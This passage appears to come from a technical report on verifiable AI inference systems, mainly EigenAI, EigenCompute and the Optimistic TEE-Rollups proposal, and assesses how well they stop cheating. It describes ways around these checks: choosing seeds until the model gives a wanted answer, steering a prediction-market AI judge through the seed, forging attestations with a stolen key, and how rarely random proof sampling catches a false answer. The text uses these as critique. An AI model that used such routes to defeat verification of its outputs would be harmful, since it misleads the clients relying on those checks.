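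EigenAI's receipts also don't stop an operator from trying random seeds until one gives the answer it wants. EigenAI's direct customer is the trading agent's operator, who writes the prompts and chooses the seeds, not the trading client whose $100,000 is at risk. If the model answers "buy" for 10% of seeds, an operator that tries twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one "buy", with a genuine receipt. The log would contain all twenty attempts, but the client couldn't read them. Fixing the seed in advance, for example as a hash of the date, would prevent this as long as the operator couldn't vary the prompt instead.

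An AI judge for a prediction market has the same weakness. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* gives the example of a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a suit. The market attracted over $200 million in bets and ended in accusations of arbitrary judgement. EigenCloud argues that an AI judge is useless if it returns "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. With a fixed seed, everyone who repeats the run gets the same verdict. But if the photographs are ambiguous, one seed may give "yes" and another "no", so whoever chooses the seed may be able to choose the winners.

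### What was running by late 2026

EigenCloud launched EigenAI around the start of October 2025, together with EigenCompute, a service that runs agents' code (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Both were early releases, and the company advised against using them in production. The first model available on EigenAI was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

At launch, no stake was at risk. According to the EigenCloud announcement, tens of millions of EIGEN, EigenLayer's own token, would be placed with an operator run by Eigen Labs, but they would be "non-slashable". Slashing was to begin with the full release, planned for the following months.

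In January 2026, EigenCloud announced that EigenAI was "live on mainnet" and described challenges and slashing as if they were already working. According to its undated documentation, however, customers have to request access and can re-run their own requests on an H100, while checks by independent operators are a goal for the full release. That release doesn't seem to have happened by early December 2026, and there seems to be no public record of anyone challenging an EigenAI result or losing a stake over one.

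The lack of slashing is therefore no evidence that the operator has been honest or that the dispute procedure works. A trading agent that used EigenAI in late 2026 would probably get a deterministic model, a receipt and the chance to repeat the run, which is more than most providers offer. But if the re-run gave a different answer, the agent could only complain publicly, and Eigen Labs would risk its reputation rather than a deposit.

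Alves and colleagues write that "millions of restaked ETH" back EigenAI, which is misleading about how much an operator could lose. According to CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained*, slashing has been active on EigenLayer since April 2025, but an operator earmarks a share of its stake for each service, and only that service can confiscate it. The whole pool was worth $4.52 billion in mid-November 2026, according to Basis Desk's *EIGEN Falls 48% as EigenCloud Collateral Drops to $4.52B* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's report. This figure doesn't measure the stake behind EigenAI, which could be zero.

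A stake held in a volatile token can also lose value quickly. Basis Desk reports that EIGEN lost 48% in four weeks. An operator that deposited $100,000 in EIGEN at the start of that period would have had a stake worth $52,000 at the end, and the checking rate needed to deter a $10,000 fraud would have risen from 9.1% to 16.1%. Attracting stakes may be difficult too. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Restaking después de la fiebre* that restaking earns hardly any fees, which gives people little reason to accept a real risk of confiscation.

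#### Agents on EigenCompute

EigenCloud's agents rely mostly on attestation rather than replay. A developer uploads a container, and EigenCompute runs it inside a TEE. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, each application gets a wallet whose private key only that exact container can use, and a blockchain record of the container's hash. This resembles tee_hee's arrangement, except that EigenCloud uses secure environments on Google Cloud's machines. A client should still check that the attestation evidence carries Google's signature.

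EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* presents the company's favourite entries from a contest in February 2026. The winner lets two agents negotiate a deal without revealing their strategies to each other. Another turns whistleblowers' tips into news reports. A third has agents analyse NASA data independently and exchange signed findings. EigenCloud describes several of the entries as demonstrations or proofs of concept, so they are evidence that developers can deploy agents this way, but not that anyone trusts the agents with much money.

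One entry, Alfred, is a personal assistant built on OpenClaw, the agent that Jin and colleagues used to test Proof-of-Guardrail. Alfred hashes its instructions when it starts and attaches the hash to every reply, so that other agents can notice if somebody has changed the instructions. The hash is useful only to a reader who also checks the attestation report, because an operator could otherwise run a different program that attaches the old hash to its replies.

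Eigen Labs has also opened a second inference service, *Darkbloom*, which sends encrypted requests to other people's idle Macs after verifying the hardware. Because it uses idle machines, it advertises prices about 50% below those of typical providers. Those Macs couldn't take part in EigenAI's re-runs, which require an H100.

### Attesting first and disputing afterwards

EigenAI uses enclaves only after somebody objects to a result. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding et al., 2025) instead proposes that the operator run the model inside a TEE from the start. The operator returns each answer with an attestation report containing hashes of the question and the answer. The client can accept the answer provisionally after about half a second. The answer becomes final when the challenge window closes, unless a challenger re-runs the model and wins a dispute. The system also requires a zero-knowledge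 proof for a small random sample of results.

This sequence clearly helps an agent that acts immediately. When the trading agent sends its trade to the exchange, it already has hardware evidence for the model's answer, while an agent on EigenAI may have only the operator's signature. However, the attestation report has no separate hash of the weights, so it identifies the model only if the attested program checks them.

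An operator with a stolen attestation key could forge an attestation and get a false answer accepted provisionally. Chan and colleagues point out that challengers could still expose the false answer, so a system with broken TEEs would work like an ordinary optimistic one. But the trading agent would have placed its order long before a challenger exposed the error. For a $1,000 trade, Chan and colleagues suggest always requiring a zero-knowledge proof, and the order would have to wait for it.

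The paper's performance figures come from simulations, and its random checks seem weaker than it claims. It treats a 1% sampling rate as the chance that the system checks any given false answer. In its algorithm, though, 1% is the chance that a whole batch is selected, and the operator then has to prove only one randomly chosen result from that batch. In a batch of 100, a particular false answer therefore has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked.

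Checking 1% of individual results would fix this, but Chan and colleagues put the cost of verifying one proof at $45. That would add an average of 45 cents per query, compared with the total cost of 7 cents per query that they give. A 1% rate would also be well below the 9.1% needed to deter a $10,000 fraud with a $100,000 stake, so the system would still depend on challengers who re-run the model voluntarily.
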